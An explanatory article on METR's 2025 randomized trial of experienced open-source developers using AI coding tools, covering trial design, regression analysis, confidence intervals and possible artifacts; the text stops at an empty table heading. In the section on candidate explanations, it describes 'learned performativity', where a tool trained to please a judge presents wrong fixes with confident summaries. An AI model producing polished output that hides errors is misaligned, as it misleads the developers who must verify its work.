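# Randomized trials of experienced developers using AI coding tools

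## Software tasks, AI coding tools and randomized trials

AI coding tools write or change software at a programmer's request. To find out whether they save programmers time, several research groups have run randomized trials, in which chance decides who may use the tools, or on which tasks. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research institute, ran one in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a task that would take these developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. The developers had expected such a task to take 76 minutes with AI, and afterwards they believed it had taken 80.

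The developers believed the tools saved them time when the tools slowed them down, and many hours of use barely changed their estimate. To explain where the extra 19 minutes went and why the developers did not notice them, we need to look at what a software task consists of and what the tools do during it.

### One bug, from report to merge

METR's participants worked on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. A project keeps its code in a repository, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. Work starts from an issue, which describes one task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Issues range from a line or two to detailed analyses, and the work they describe can take minutes or hours.

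Becker and colleagues illustrate the usual process with a bug in pandas, a popular Python library for handling tables of data. Someone had reported that the library's correlation function returned values well above 1. A correlation lies between −1 and 1 by definition, so something was clearly wrong, but the report did not establish how to fix it. A contributor wrote a fix that "clips" the result, moving any value outside the permitted range to the nearest end of that range. At this stage a developer would normally also run the project's tests, which are short programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and would add a new test for the bug.

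The contributor then opened a pull request, a proposed code change that other developers can inspect before it takes effect. pandas' *BUG: Clip corr edge cases between -1.0 and 1.0* (2025) contains 11 commits (saved steps of work) and edits the release notes, which list changes for users.

Once a pull request is open, the hosting site can run automatic checks on it. These typically include the tests and a linter, which flags breaches of the project's formatting rules. According to GitHub's documentation, a pull request can usually be merged after a check succeeds, but if a check fails or times out, a person usually has to look at the details first. GitHub's *Defining the mergeability of pull requests* describes settings a project can use to block a merge until the required tests pass, or until more than one reviewer has approved the change.

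Another developer, often one of the project's maintainers, reviews the change by reading it and trying it out to check its correctness, performance and fit with the project's style. In the pandas case, the reviewer asked whether other functions needed a similar fix. Tests cannot answer a question like that because it concerns code that the pull request didn't change. After review, the contributor makes any requested changes, and the project merges the pull request, which makes it part of the code and closes the issue. The pandas fix was merged on 25 March 2025. Some projects have only one contributor, and some merge changes without any review.

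The fix was too broad. The code that the contributor changed also computes covariance, a related measure with no upper limit, and the fix clipped that too. The follow-up report by j-hendricks, *BUG: DataFrame.corr clips values when cov=True*, includes a four-row table with one empty row, for which the covariance function returned 1.0 in every cell. With the empty row removed, the function returned the correct values, which ranged from about 2.3 to 13. In the discussion under the original pandas pull request, a project member agreed that the clipping should apply only to correlations and asked for another pull request to correct it.

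Neither the checks nor the review stopped an error that any user could confirm in seconds. A test of covariance on a table with missing values would have exposed it, but somebody would have had to think of writing that test. Automated checks can confirm that code runs, passes the existing tests, follows the formatting rules and has the required approvals, but people generally have to decide what the correct behaviour is, whether the tests cover the cases that matter, and whether the change fits the rest of the project well enough for others to maintain it.

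This property is called verifiability, meaning how easily and completely someone can check that a piece of work succeeded. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. A filled-in sudoku grid is easy to check, and the check is complete because the solution is correct if every row, column and box is in order. Tests on a pull request are also easy to run, but the pandas fix shows how incomplete they can be, which matters for the claim that AI is dependable wherever a machine can check its output. METR's trial counted the developer's working time until the change was ready to merge, including any repairs after review, rather than stopping when tests passed.

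### Autocomplete, chat and agents

Code editors offered autocomplete long before language models existed. If a project contains a function called `add_two_numbers` and the developer types `add_tw`, the editor finds the name in the code and offers to complete it. AI autocomplete uses a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text and code, to suggest new code. When the developer types the opening line of `add_two_numbers(a, b)`, it suggests the body, `return a + b`. The developer keeps working in the editor and accepts or ignores each suggestion, which is usually one or a few lines long.

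With a chat tool, such as ChatGPT in a web browser, the developer describes a problem in words and gets back an explanation or a block of code. The model has access only to what the developer pastes in, and the developer copies the answer into the project by hand.

A coding agent is an LLM with access to the project. It searches and edits files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again until it marks the task as done. For the pandas bug, an agent would look for the correlation function, change it, run the tests and present the edited lines for the developer to accept or reject, so more of the developer's work is checking code rather than writing it.

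Cursor, Anysphere's code editor, combines autocomplete, chat and an agent mode in one program. METR gave its participants Cursor subscriptions but let them use other tools. On the issues for which AI was allowed, they used Cursor's agent mode on 55% and its chat on 48%, with some overlap, and had AI autocomplete running on the vast majority. The models were mostly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. The early-2025 result therefore covers more than autocomplete, but the agents of that time worked in short bursts. Becker and colleagues note that normal use of Cursor drew no more than a few thousand tokens (word fragments) from a model, which is little text for exploring a large codebase.

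By early 2026, use had shifted from autocomplete toward agents. In *The third era of AI software development*, Truell (2026), a co-founder of Cursor's developer, Anysphere, reports that Cursor had about 2.5 times as many autocomplete users as agent users in March 2025, but twice as many agent users as autocomplete users by February 2026. The post promotes the company's new agents and covers only one product, so its figures are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size among programmers in general. METR (2026) also found that open-source developers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025, and put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits at about 4%.

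Truell describes newer "cloud agents" that each have their own virtual machine, work for hours without supervision, and return logs, video recordings and previews for a person to review. He says such agents created 35% of the pull requests the company merged internally. In April, InfoQ (2026) reported that Cursor 3's new interface prioritizes managing several parallel agents over editing files, though users can switch back. Developers who start an agent on one issue and work on another while it runs no longer spend a single stretch of time on each task, which makes it harder to run a trial that measures minutes per task.

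### Why the trials rely on chance

Comparing the issues developers did with AI against the ones they did without it can give a biased estimate of AI's effect, because developers choose AI for the tasks that suit it. Suppose AI makes no difference to a developer's speed. She uses it for routine issues, which take her 30 minutes either way, and works by hand on the hard ones, which take her two hours either way. In her records, the issues done with AI will look four times as fast. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, if she uses AI only when she is stuck.

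A randomized trial decides by chance when a developer may use AI. In METR's trial, each developer listed real issues in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then assigned each issue to one of two conditions. On AI-allowed issues, the developer could use any AI tool or none. On AI-disallowed issues, the developer could not use generative AI, including LLM autocomplete, but could still use older autocomplete and ordinary search engines. Because the assignment doesn't depend on difficulty, each condition should have a similar mix of easy and hard issues if there are enough of them, and any remaining difference in average time comes from the permission to use AI. The coin flip assigns permission rather than use, and developers prompted no model on about 16% of the AI-allowed issues whose screen recordings the researchers labelled.

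One issue in the trial involved a function in stdlib, a JavaScript library, that splits text into sentences. The function treated every extra punctuation mark as a separate sentence, so it split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The issue was randomly assigned to the AI-disallowed condition, and the fix took 24 minutes, with no more time needed after review. Nobody can find out how long it would have taken with AI, because the developer cannot solve the same bug afresh. Measuring the effect of AI therefore requires averaging over many issues.

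Researchers can randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, as METR did, or they can assign people, so that each participant uses AI for all of the work or none of it. Developers and their projects differ greatly in speed, so if METR had divided its 16 participants into two groups of eight, a couple of unusually fast people in one group could have hidden a real effect or created a false one. When each issue is randomized, each developer can contribute to both conditions (the average was about 15 issues per person), and a fast developer lowers the average completion time in both.

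When a trial randomizes tasks, developers know that they may have to do any task they submit without AI, so they can leave out the ones for which they most want it. A participant in METR's repeat trial of late 2025 admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 by hand. Randomizing developers instead eases this problem, because each developer works under the same rule whichever tasks she picks. But METR expects that this would lead even more developers who dislike working without AI to stay out of the study, since they would risk losing it for all their tasks rather than half. Randomizing developers also gives less statistical power, so a study of the same size is more likely to miss a real effect. Neither design is clearly better, but for a small group of very different developers, randomizing by task seems the sensible choice, provided that they submit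 their tasks honestly.

### Three candidate explanations

If the coin flip had instead put the punctuation bug among the tasks where AI was allowed, and AI had increased the time from 24 minutes to 29, what could have taken up the extra five minutes?

The capability shortfall explanation is that the system could not do the task well enough. The agent's fix might handle a row of exclamation marks but fail on "HOW DARE YOU?!?!", another example from the same issue, and the developer would end up writing the code.

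According to the learned performativity explanation, training rewarded AI tools for output that looked good to a judge, so their output looks better than it works. For example, a tool might present a wrong fix with neat comments and a confident summary, and the developer would be slow to notice the error.

Workflow overhead is the time developers spend prompting, waiting, reviewing, repairing and switching between tasks because they use AI. Even a correct fix might take longer to request, wait for and read than to type by hand.

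More than one of these can be true of the same issue, and timing alone cannot cleanly separate them, because a poor fix also takes time to repair. Nate Rush, one of the two lead authors on METR's paper, guessed that many factors contributed, with at least five likely and at least nine more that the study could not rule out. His reply is quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025) that shares the paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The paper itself examines 21 factors. Several concern the limits of the tools and several concern lost time, but none concerns what the models' training rewarded, so the trial can offer only indirect evidence on learned performativity.

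## METR's 2025 trial: design, estimate and result

### The developers and their projects

METR looked for maintainers of large open-source projects through professional contacts, machine-learning forums, and GitHub searches for active contributors to popular repositories. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, and METR narrowed them down to about 20 with a substantial record on their project. Several dropped out early. METR also stopped collecting work from three others, two because their projects had paused development and one because of widespread cheating on the first set of issues. The results cover the remaining 16.

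On average, these developers had worked on their repository for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. Twelve of the 16 were roughly top-ten contributors to their project by number of commits. The trial therefore compares AI-assisted work with a demanding standard, the unassisted work of some of the people who know the code best.

The projects include scikit-learn and Hugging Face's transformers, two widely used machine-learning libraries, and GHC, the main Haskell compiler. The average repository was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code and 23,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them. A few very large or popular projects raise these averages. Transformers has 147,000 stars but supplied only two of the trial's 246 issues. Stdlib, the JavaScript library with the punctuation bug, has eight million lines and supplied 39. Of the 11 projects that Becker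 and colleagues name, eight have fewer than 15,000 stars and seven have fewer than a million lines. They are still big, mature codebases, and the smallest of the 11 has about 60,000 lines.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour, which gave them no reason to hurry, though this applied equally to both conditions. A bonus for each finished issue would have encouraged them to work quickly, but also to split issues into smaller ones or lower their standards.

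Thirteen developers received subscriptions to Cursor Pro, the paid version of the editor, and the other three already had one. Only seven of the 16 had used Cursor before, although most had spent tens to hundreds of hours using LLMs. In a half-hour introductory call, METR trained each developer to give Cursor's agent a file and an instruction, accept its changes and undo them. In recordings of the AI-allowed work, developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 34% of issues, the same model's "thinking" mode (which writes out its reasoning before it answers) on 25%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%. The developers completed most of the issues in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus.

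### From issue list to recorded time

Each developer first listed at least ten issues, totalling 20 to 40 hours of work, that they wanted to do on their project anyway. METR asked them to break large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where they could. For each issue, the developers wrote a short description, labelled it as a bug fix, a new feature, an exploration or a refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), and gave the two forecasts, with and without AI. In the second half of the trial, they also rated their experience with that type of task and how much documentation they would need to consult.

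METR then randomly assigned the listed issues to the two conditions. For 25 early issues it used block randomization, which keeps the conditions balanced within small groups of issues, but it switched to the simulated coin flip because the developers' lists were too short for blocks. Excluding those 25 issues gives a slowdown of 20%, so the change of method hardly affects the result.

After the conditions were assigned, the developers could work on the issues in any order and at any time. They recorded their screens, noted which AI models they used and for what, and rated how much effort each issue required. METR checked in with them during the trial, sometimes sent tips on using Cursor, and interviewed them at the end.

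The developers reported their own times in two parts. Initial implementation time covered everything up to opening the pull request, including understanding the issue and writing tests. Post-review time covered the changes that reviewers asked for. Both counted only active work, so if a reviewer took three days to respond and the corrections then took 20 minutes, the developer reported 20 minutes. Most of the work came before review. Post-review time averaged 9 minutes on AI-disallowed issues and 15 minutes on AI-allowed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 12% of issues had not received a review by the end of the trial, so METR estimated their post-review times.

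Time per issue is called a fixed outcome measure because the developers defined each issue before they knew whether they could use AI on it, and they couldn't improve the figure by writing longer code or splitting the same work into more pull requests. For each hour an issue was forecast to take without AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code when AI was allowed. That difference isn't statistically significant, but measuring output in lines of code could have made AI appear to increase productivity.

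The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Assigning each issue by a fair coin flip would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. Each developer completed between 2 and 28 issues.

### From 34% to 19%

The simplest estimate of AI's effect is the average time on AI-allowed issues divided by the average time on AI-disallowed ones, which gives a slowdown of 34%. METR's main estimate is 19%, and most of the difference comes from chance differences between the issues assigned to each group.

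Developers forecast that, without AI, the issues later assigned to the AI-allowed group would take an average of 116 minutes and the others 106, so the AI-allowed issues were probably somewhat harder. Chance alone would often produce an imbalance this large (p = 0.28), but it still distorts the comparison because harder issues take longer. Dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts, about 1.09, already reduces the estimated slowdown to roughly 22%.

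Becker and colleagues make the correction issue by issue, with a regression:

log T = a + b·AI + d·log(F) + error

The terms are as follows.

- T is the time the issue took, including changes after review. The logarithm is the natural one.
- AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI on the issue and 0 if it did not.
- F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for the difficulty of the issue.
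- a sets the general level, and so absorbs any overall tendency to forecast too high or too low.
- b is the effect of allowing AI, on the log scale.
- d describes how actual times grow with forecasts. If d is 1, an issue with twice the forecast takes twice as long, and if d is below 1 it takes less than twice as long.
- The error is whatever remains: a bug that turned out to be simple, a bad night's sleep, a reviewer with many requests.

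Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, finds the values of a, b and d that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so AI's effect is a percentage change in completion time. A percentage suits the data better than a fixed number of minutes, because an extra 20 minutes would triple the length of a ten-minute fix but barely lengthen a job that takes all day.

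Recht (2025) describes the equation more plainly in *Are developers finally out of a job*, a sceptical blog post about the trial. In this version, the time for a task is the developer's estimate multiplied by a constant that depends on whether AI was allowed and by a random "fudge factor". This leaves out d, in effect setting it to 1. The developer who fixed the punctuation bug in stdlib forecast 60 minutes without AI and took 24, so if a is 0 and d is 1, the fudge factor was 0.4. Allowing AI, with everything else the same, would multiply the 24 minutes by 1.19, giving the 29 minutes supposed earlier.

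Besides correcting for the uneven draw, the forecasts make an effect of AI easier to distinguish from noise. On AI-disallowed issues, the correlation between the forecast and the actual time was 0.59, so the forecasts account for about a third of the variation in how many minutes the issues took. The regression removes that variation. Using the forecasts doesn't introduce bias, because the developers made them before the coin flip and its outcome could not affect them.

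Recht would have preferred only the means and standard deviations of the times in each condition, arguing that this design can't estimate the effect precisely. But the raw means give the 34% slowdown, which is larger than the regression's estimate and partly reflects harder issues, so the regression is the more cautious analysis here. Recht also asked METR to publish the underlying data. METR links to a public copy of the full dataset, so anyone can try another model.

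### Converting the coefficient into a percentage

The estimate of b is about 0.175. Converting it from logarithms to ordinary time gives exp(0.175), or about 1.19, which is a slowdown of 19%.

METR gives the 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%. If METR repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. METR calculates the interval on the log scale, where it extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of b. On that scale, the endpoints are log(1.02), or about 0.02, and log(1.39), or about 0.33. They are 0.31 apart, and dividing by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.08.

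| | b | exp(b) | Time with AI allowed, if the issue takes 100 minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of interval | 0.02 | 1.02 | 102 minutes |
| Estimate | 0.175 | 1.19 | 119 minutes |
| Upper end of interval | 0.33 | 1.39 | 139 minutes |

The estimate is a little more than twice its standard error, so it barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data are fairly strong evidence against a large speedup for this group, but it is much less certain whether the slowdown was trivial or severe.

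The conversion assumes that the errors have the same spread in both conditions. Without that assumption, exp(b) compares typical times but not total hours. Suppose two issues would each take 60 minutes without AI, and AI halves the time for one and doubles it for the other. The effects cancel on the log scale, so b is zero, but the total rises from 120 minutes to 150, an increase of 25%. The 19% would therefore understate the extra hours if AI made completion times more variable, and overstate them if AI made times less variable. Becker and colleagues state this assumption in their derivation.

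When the issues in each condition are ranked from quickest to slowest, the AI-allowed issues took longer at almost every percentile, so a few extremely slow issues don't seem to explain the result.

### The effect of permission

The coin flip determined only whether AI was allowed, so b is the effect of allowing AI rather than of using it. Developers prompted no model in about 16% of the labelled recordings of AI-allowed work. METR also found three cases of AI use in 54 recordings of work where it was forbidden, at least one apparently accidental.

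Keeping every issue, including these, in its randomly assigned condition avoids the bias from developers choosing when to use AI. Dropping these issues and comparing the rest by whether developers actually used AI would undo the randomization and bring that bias back. The comparison by assigned condition estimates the effect of the assignment, which is slightly different from the effect of using AI.

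Permission to use AI raised the share of issues with some prompting from about 6% to about 84%, a difference of 78 percentage points. If permission affected completion time only on issues where it changed whether the developer prompted a model, the slowdown on those issues would be about 25% (0.175 / 0.78 ≈ 0.22 on the log scale). I would not rely on this rough estimate, because developers had AI autocomplete running on many issues where they wrote no prompt. The people labelling the recordings also started with the shorter ones, so the percentages may not hold for the whole trial.

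For many purposes, the effect of allowing AI tools is more useful to know than the effect of using them, because a company can decide whether its programmers may use the tools, but the programmers decide when to use them. Allowing the tools can do harm if developers can't tell when a tool is slowing them down and so don't stop using it. The developers in this trial believed the tools were speeding them up.

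### How firm the estimate is

The same 246 issues can yield different standard errors, depending on what one treats as random.

METR's main interval uses HC3 standard errors, which allow the errors to be larger for some issues than for others but treat the issues as independent. Issues from the same developer may not be independent. If a developer always underestimates how long things will take, that person's errors will all be in the same direction, and 15 such issues carry less information than 15 issues from 15 people. Clustered standard errors allow for this, but the ordinary version tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. Because the trial had only 16 developers, Becker and colleagues also tried two bias-corrected versions. All of these methods gave similar intervals.

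METR also tried a two-stage bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of developers at random from the original 16, then draws issues at random from each one's list, and recalculates the effect each time. This gave a somewhat wider interval. The lower end of the main interval is only +2%, so it would not have to widen much to include zero.

Which interval is right depends on the question. For the effect of AI on these 16 developers' work, the main source of chance is the random assignment of each issue, and clustering isn't clearly necessary. For a claim about experienced open-source developers in general, the choice of developers matters too, so the wider interval is more appropriate. Even that interval would probably understate the uncertainty, since METR did not draw the developers at random from any larger population.

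Becker and colleagues found similar slowdowns when they ran the regression without forecasts, with forecasts for AI-allowed work instead of those for work without AI, or with a separate baseline for each developer.

In a later account of how it presented the trial, METR (2025) acknowledged that the slowdown is less statistically robust than the finding that developers misjudged AI's effect. The end of the interval nearest to a speedup is close to zero, but still far from the roughly 20% speedup that developers believed they had gained. METR considered mentioning only this overestimate in the heading of its main chart. It kept the slowdown in because it trusted the measurement and thought a real effect should be stated, even one in some tension with its earlier research on how long a task AI agents can complete. That decision seems fair, as long as readers take the direction of the effect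 more seriously than the exact 19%.

### Differences between developers

Recht objects that the equation contains a single effect of AI, as though everyone experienced the same slowdown. But Becker and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each developer by adding terms to the regression that let b vary. By these estimates, AI slowed 12 of the 16 developers and sped up the other four.

The trial found a slowdown for 12 of the 16 developers, but the numbers are too small to be evidence that the others had worked out how to use the tools well. The standard error for all 246 issues is about 0.08, and for a developer with 15 issues it would be about four times as large, or 0.32. If AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%, that much noise would still make around three in ten appear to work faster with AI, so about 11 of the 16 would be expected to show a slowdown. The developers may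 well have differed in how AI affected them, but a count like this can't show it.

Reinhart (2025) suggests a hierarchical model instead, in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a page that offers the trial's data for statistical exercises. Such a model estimates the average effect and the variation between developers together, and pulls each individual estimate towards the average, most strongly for developers with few issues. This would stop a developer with only two issues from looking like an extreme case. But it would not add information beyond what those two issues contain, and METR advises relying on the aggregate.

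A varying effect weakens the main result less than Recht's objection might suggest. Because a coin flip decided which issues allowed AI, b still estimates an average of the individual effects on the log scale, with more weight on developers who contributed more issues. Recht also objects that developers chose the order of their tasks, so the errors on different tasks can't be independent. This objection concerns the design of the experiment as well as the arithmetic.

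### What METR says the result does not show

Becker and colleagues caution that the 16 participants and their projects do not represent most software work, so the trial does not show that AI fails to speed up most developers. They think the slowdown partly reflects how well the developers knew their code and how large and mature the projects were. They say the results are compatible with substantial speedups on small new projects or in code the developer has never seen. The trial provides no evidence about work other than programming, and it covers only part of a maintainer's work, which also includes reviewing other people's code and discussing designs.

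The list also covers ways of using the tools. Generating many candidate solutions and picking the best, training the system on the particular repository, or getting much more practice might have helped these same developers. The one developer who had reported over 50 hours with Cursor worked about 25% faster with AI. But after the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that he had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial, and adding his issues to that group moved its estimate to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show how much practice matters.

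METR makes no prediction about later models, even for similar developers on similar projects. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the finding as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in a specific setting. It presents the method as having more lasting use, because a similar trial could give early warning if AI tools began to speed up AI research itself.

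## Could the experiment itself have produced the slowdown?

If something in METR's procedure made AI-allowed issues appear to take longer than they did, the true effect on these developers could be zero or even a speedup. Other objections concern only whether the result generalizes, since AI could have slowed these 16 people on these issues and still have helped other programmers, or the same ones after more practice.

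Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors, ten of which are possible artifacts of the experiment. They judged five of the ten unlikely to have contributed to the slowdown and could not reach a clear view on the other five.

Many of METR's checks split the issues into groups and compare the slowdowns, but the trial was too small to do this well. If METR splits the 246 issues into halves, the standard error is about 0.11 for each half and about 0.16 for the difference between them. The latter is twice the standard error of the main estimate. The difference would be statistically significant only if it were at least as large as the gap between no slowdown and a 37% slowdown. So when METR finds "similar" slowdowns in two groups, the true effects may still differ a good deal.

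### Bad luck

The lower end of the main interval, +2%, is close enough to zero that luck is a possible, though unlikely, explanation for the slowdown. One participant, who maintains jsdom (a JavaScript imitation of a web browser), wondered afterwards whether luck had played a part. With AI allowed, he spent 4 hours and 7 minutes on a performance problem he had expected to solve in 30 minutes, and 4 hours and 20 minutes on a batch of tests he had expected to write in an hour. But he misjudged tasks in both directions and in both conditions. Without AI, one bug fix took him 6 minutes instead of 20, and an infrastructure task took 90 minutes instead of 60.

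Because the regression uses logarithms, a couple of extreme tasks have limited influence. The two long tasks overran by factors of about eight and four, and together they contribute roughly 0.03 of the estimated coefficient of 0.175. Without them, the slowdown would still be around 16%.

### Reported times and missing reviews

The developers timed themselves, so they could have misreported how long they took. But they thought AI had helped them, and any bias from that belief should have shortened the times they reported for AI-allowed issues. METR also compared the reported times with the length of the screen recordings. On the same subset of issues, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the reports.

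Individual reports were less exact. METR labelled 128 recordings in detail but analysed only 74, excluding the rest for cheating, faulty recordings, or a gap of more than 20% between recorded and reported times. Reporting errors would bias the result only if they differed systematically between the two conditions, and the close match between 25% and 24% suggests that they did not. I think this answers the objection about self-reporting.

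The review data are less complete. Nobody had reviewed 27 of the issues by the end of the trial, so METR assigned each one the average post-review time for its condition. To test the effect of this choice, METR also assumed an hour of post-review work for every unreviewed issue in one condition and none in the other, then did the reverse. The averages were 9 and 15 minutes, so both assumptions are extreme. They gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%. Both estimates are positive, but if the standard error remained near 0.08, the confidence interval around 14% would extend slightly below zero.

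Reinhart describes a larger gap in the public dataset, where post-review times begin only halfway through the study. If that is right, METR's test covers only some of the missing values. A rough calculation suggests that the gap would not matter much. The average issue took two hours, and a raw ratio of 1.34 between the conditions implies about 101 minutes without AI and 135 with it. Post-review work accounts for 9 of those minutes without AI and 15 with it. Removing all of it leaves 92 and 120 minutes, which reduces the raw slowdown from 34% to about 30%.

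### Dropped issues

If developers skipped the hard AI-disallowed issues and finished the easy ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. METR therefore asked developers to commit to every issue on their lists, but three left seven AI-disallowed issues unfinished and four left six AI-allowed ones. Among developers who left nothing unfinished in this way, the slowdown was 21%, close to the overall figure.

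The developers also deliberately dropped 24 issues. Eleven had turned out to be too hard, five no longer mattered, and other people had already dealt with three. The developers told METR that AI access had not influenced these decisions, and METR checked the issues by hand and found no sign that it had.

I find this less reassuring than METR does, because Becker and colleagues explain why these issues were dropped but not how many came from each condition. Adding the 13 unfinished issues to the completed ones gives 142 AI-allowed issues and 117 AI-disallowed ones. If all 24 dropped issues had been AI-disallowed, the original split would have been 142 to 141. Chance can also explain the uneven split, and there is no direct evidence that developers gave up more readily without AI. But if they did, the AI-disallowed group lost some of its hardest issues. The regression cannot fully correct for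 that, because the developers discovered the difficulty only after making their forecasts.

Even if all 11 of the issues that proved too hard were AI-disallowed, they would have needed to take about seven times as long as other AI-disallowed issues with the same forecasts to cancel the slowdown entirely. That is a lot, even for abandoned issues, so dropped issues probably did not create the slowdown, though they could have exaggerated it.

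### The order of work

The developers chose the order of their issues after they knew which ones allowed AI. If they did the AI-disallowed issues while they were fresh and left the others until they were tired, the AI-allowed issues would take longer even if AI helped.

Recht makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that work on one issue in METR's trial affects the next. A developer may be sluggish by the fourth task in a row, or faster with a new tool after using it eight times. This would violate the stable unit treatment value assumption, which randomized trials normally rely on. Here it means that the time an issue takes doesn't depend on how other issues were assigned.

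Recht is right that the assumption fails, but a spillover biases the comparison only if it affects the two conditions unequally. Tiredness that affects both equally just adds noise. A check by METR also partly addresses the example about learning. The slowdown hardly changed when METR left out up to the first eight AI-allowed issues that each developer worked on.

Bias from an uneven task order is harder to exclude. The jsdom maintainer published his tasks in the order he did them. Seven of the first eleven allowed AI, but only two of the last eight did. If he got faster as he settled back into the code, his AI-allowed tasks would look slower than they should. Chance could easily produce an order like this, and no developer told METR about arranging work by condition. Still, METR did not see the developers' whole workflow and says it cannot fully rule out the bias. Reinhart's list of variables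 in the public data includes no dates or task order, so outside analysts could not test for the bias with those variables alone.

Rule-breaking is a smaller worry, because it made the two conditions more alike, which would normally shrink an effect rather than create one.

### Overuse of AI because of the study

The developers knew that METR was studying AI, and its instructions welcomed them to a "Human Uplift Pilot". METR told them to use AI only as much as they found helpful, but several said that taking part sometimes led them to use it unproductively. Such overuse could have turned a speedup into a slowdown, because a developer who normally uses AI only where it works well might save time with it, but lose time when trying it on everything.

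METR asked the developers afterwards whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. In their summary of the evidence, Becker and colleagues report similar slowdowns for normal use and overuse, but in the chart caption they write that developers who experimented or used AI as much as possible slowed down more. Both can be true if the difference is small compared with the noise. Either way, the developers who reported normal use were also slower with AI, which matters more for judging whether AI slowed developers down at all. But there were only 16 developers, and they classified their own behaviour, so overuse may account for part of the 19% slowdown.

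Being recorded could also have reduced the slowdown. The jsdom maintainer said the recordings kept him from drifting to other things. Another participant said that in ordinary work he had often browsed social media for much longer than a prompt took to run, which cancelled out the time AI saved. He was more conscientious during the study. If others were too, the trial may have understated how much AI slows developers in normal use.

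### Extra work on AI-allowed issues

An issue's description rarely specifies how much work to do. With AI available, a developer might add tests or tidy nearby code when they otherwise wouldn't bother. The issue would then take longer because the developer did more work.

The best evidence that tasks grew in scope when AI was allowed is that developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour (p = 0.16). If AI had no effect on the amount of code, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in six. If all the extra code were as useful as the rest, the developers would have produced about 24% more per hour worked, despite the slowdown. If two-fifths of it were useful, they would have produced roughly as much per hour as they did without AI. This calculation is crude, because longer code can do the same job as shorter code, and programs can generate whole files automatically.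 But it shows that modest growth in scope could considerably change how one interprets the result.

METR asked the developers whether their AI-allowed issues had grown in scope. Those who said yes had a smaller slowdown than those who said no, the opposite of what one would expect if extra work explained the result. The interviews were mixed. One developer said AI made him willing to make tedious changes he would otherwise have questioned, while another thought his experience determined the scope whatever tool he used.

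Even if the issues grew in scope when developers used AI, they still took longer. But developers who did more work in that time may not have been less productive. The answers about scope creep are only weak evidence against this possibility, since people may not notice when a task grows.

### Inexperience with Cursor

Most of the developers were new to Cursor, so critics could reasonably suspect that METR had measured beginners struggling with a new editor. METR checked this in several ways:

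- Developers with and without previous Cursor experience had similar slowdowns. Experience with GitHub Copilot, an AI autocomplete tool, or with web chat tools made no clear difference either.
- Some developers used another editor for AI-disallowed work and may have been quicker in it. Among those who used comparable editors in both conditions, the slowdown was 24%.
- METR also grouped the issues by how many hours the developer had used Cursor at the time, counting both earlier use and AI-allowed work during the trial. The slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours.

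The dispute is mostly about developers with more than 50 hours of experience. The apparent 25% speedup in that group disappeared when a second developer, who had worked more slowly with AI, corrected his report of his earlier experience. METR left its original chart unchanged, to treat all the developers' reports consistently, and added the correction in a footnote.

The correction removes the main evidence for a speedup after 50 hours of use, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. It is also a reason to be careful with the whole comparison, because if one of 16 developers got his own experience so wrong, others may have made smaller errors. Even a clear speedup among heavy users would be ambiguous. Becker and colleagues point out that people who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at working without it, which would slow their unaided work and make AI look more helpful by comparison.

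The jsdom maintainer had little experience with coding agents, partly because his employer barred him from using most outside AI tools at work. But he doubts that this explains much of the slowdown, because he finds agent mode easy to learn and thinks the large, established codebase and the tools' unreliability mattered more. He thinks a developer who used agents every day could gain by writing standing instructions for them, but he did not consider this worthwhile for nine tasks spread over a few weekends. He also expects running several agents in parallel to help more than doing tasks one at a time, as he did in the study.

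These checks are fairly good evidence that the developers could operate the tool, but they provide little evidence about expert use. In either case, the developers' inexperience may limit how widely the result applies, but it doesn't make the result wrong, because the trial measured the effect of AI on these developers with the skills they had.

### What another trial might find

The selection of people and tasks also limits the result. During recruitment, METR heard no objection to giving up AI on half the issues, but one developer said afterwards that having to do so would probably keep him out of another such trial. The participant who admitted to browsing social media also said he had held back tasks he considered too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended new projects.

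The tasks were smaller and more clearly defined than usual. This might favour AI, which tends to do better on well-specified work, but experienced developers are quick at such work too, so the net effect could be a larger or smaller slowdown.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates how far the result might generalize. It treats the measured effect as the sum of the average effect across all studies of this kind, a departure from that average due to this study's particular conditions, and sampling error. A single trial provides no data on how much effects vary from study to study, so the analysis relies on assumptions about that variation. It uses one very broad assumption and two based on collections of randomized trials, one from economics and one from medicine.

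| Basis for the assumed variation | Probability that the average effect is a slowdown | Likely range in another study, for an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
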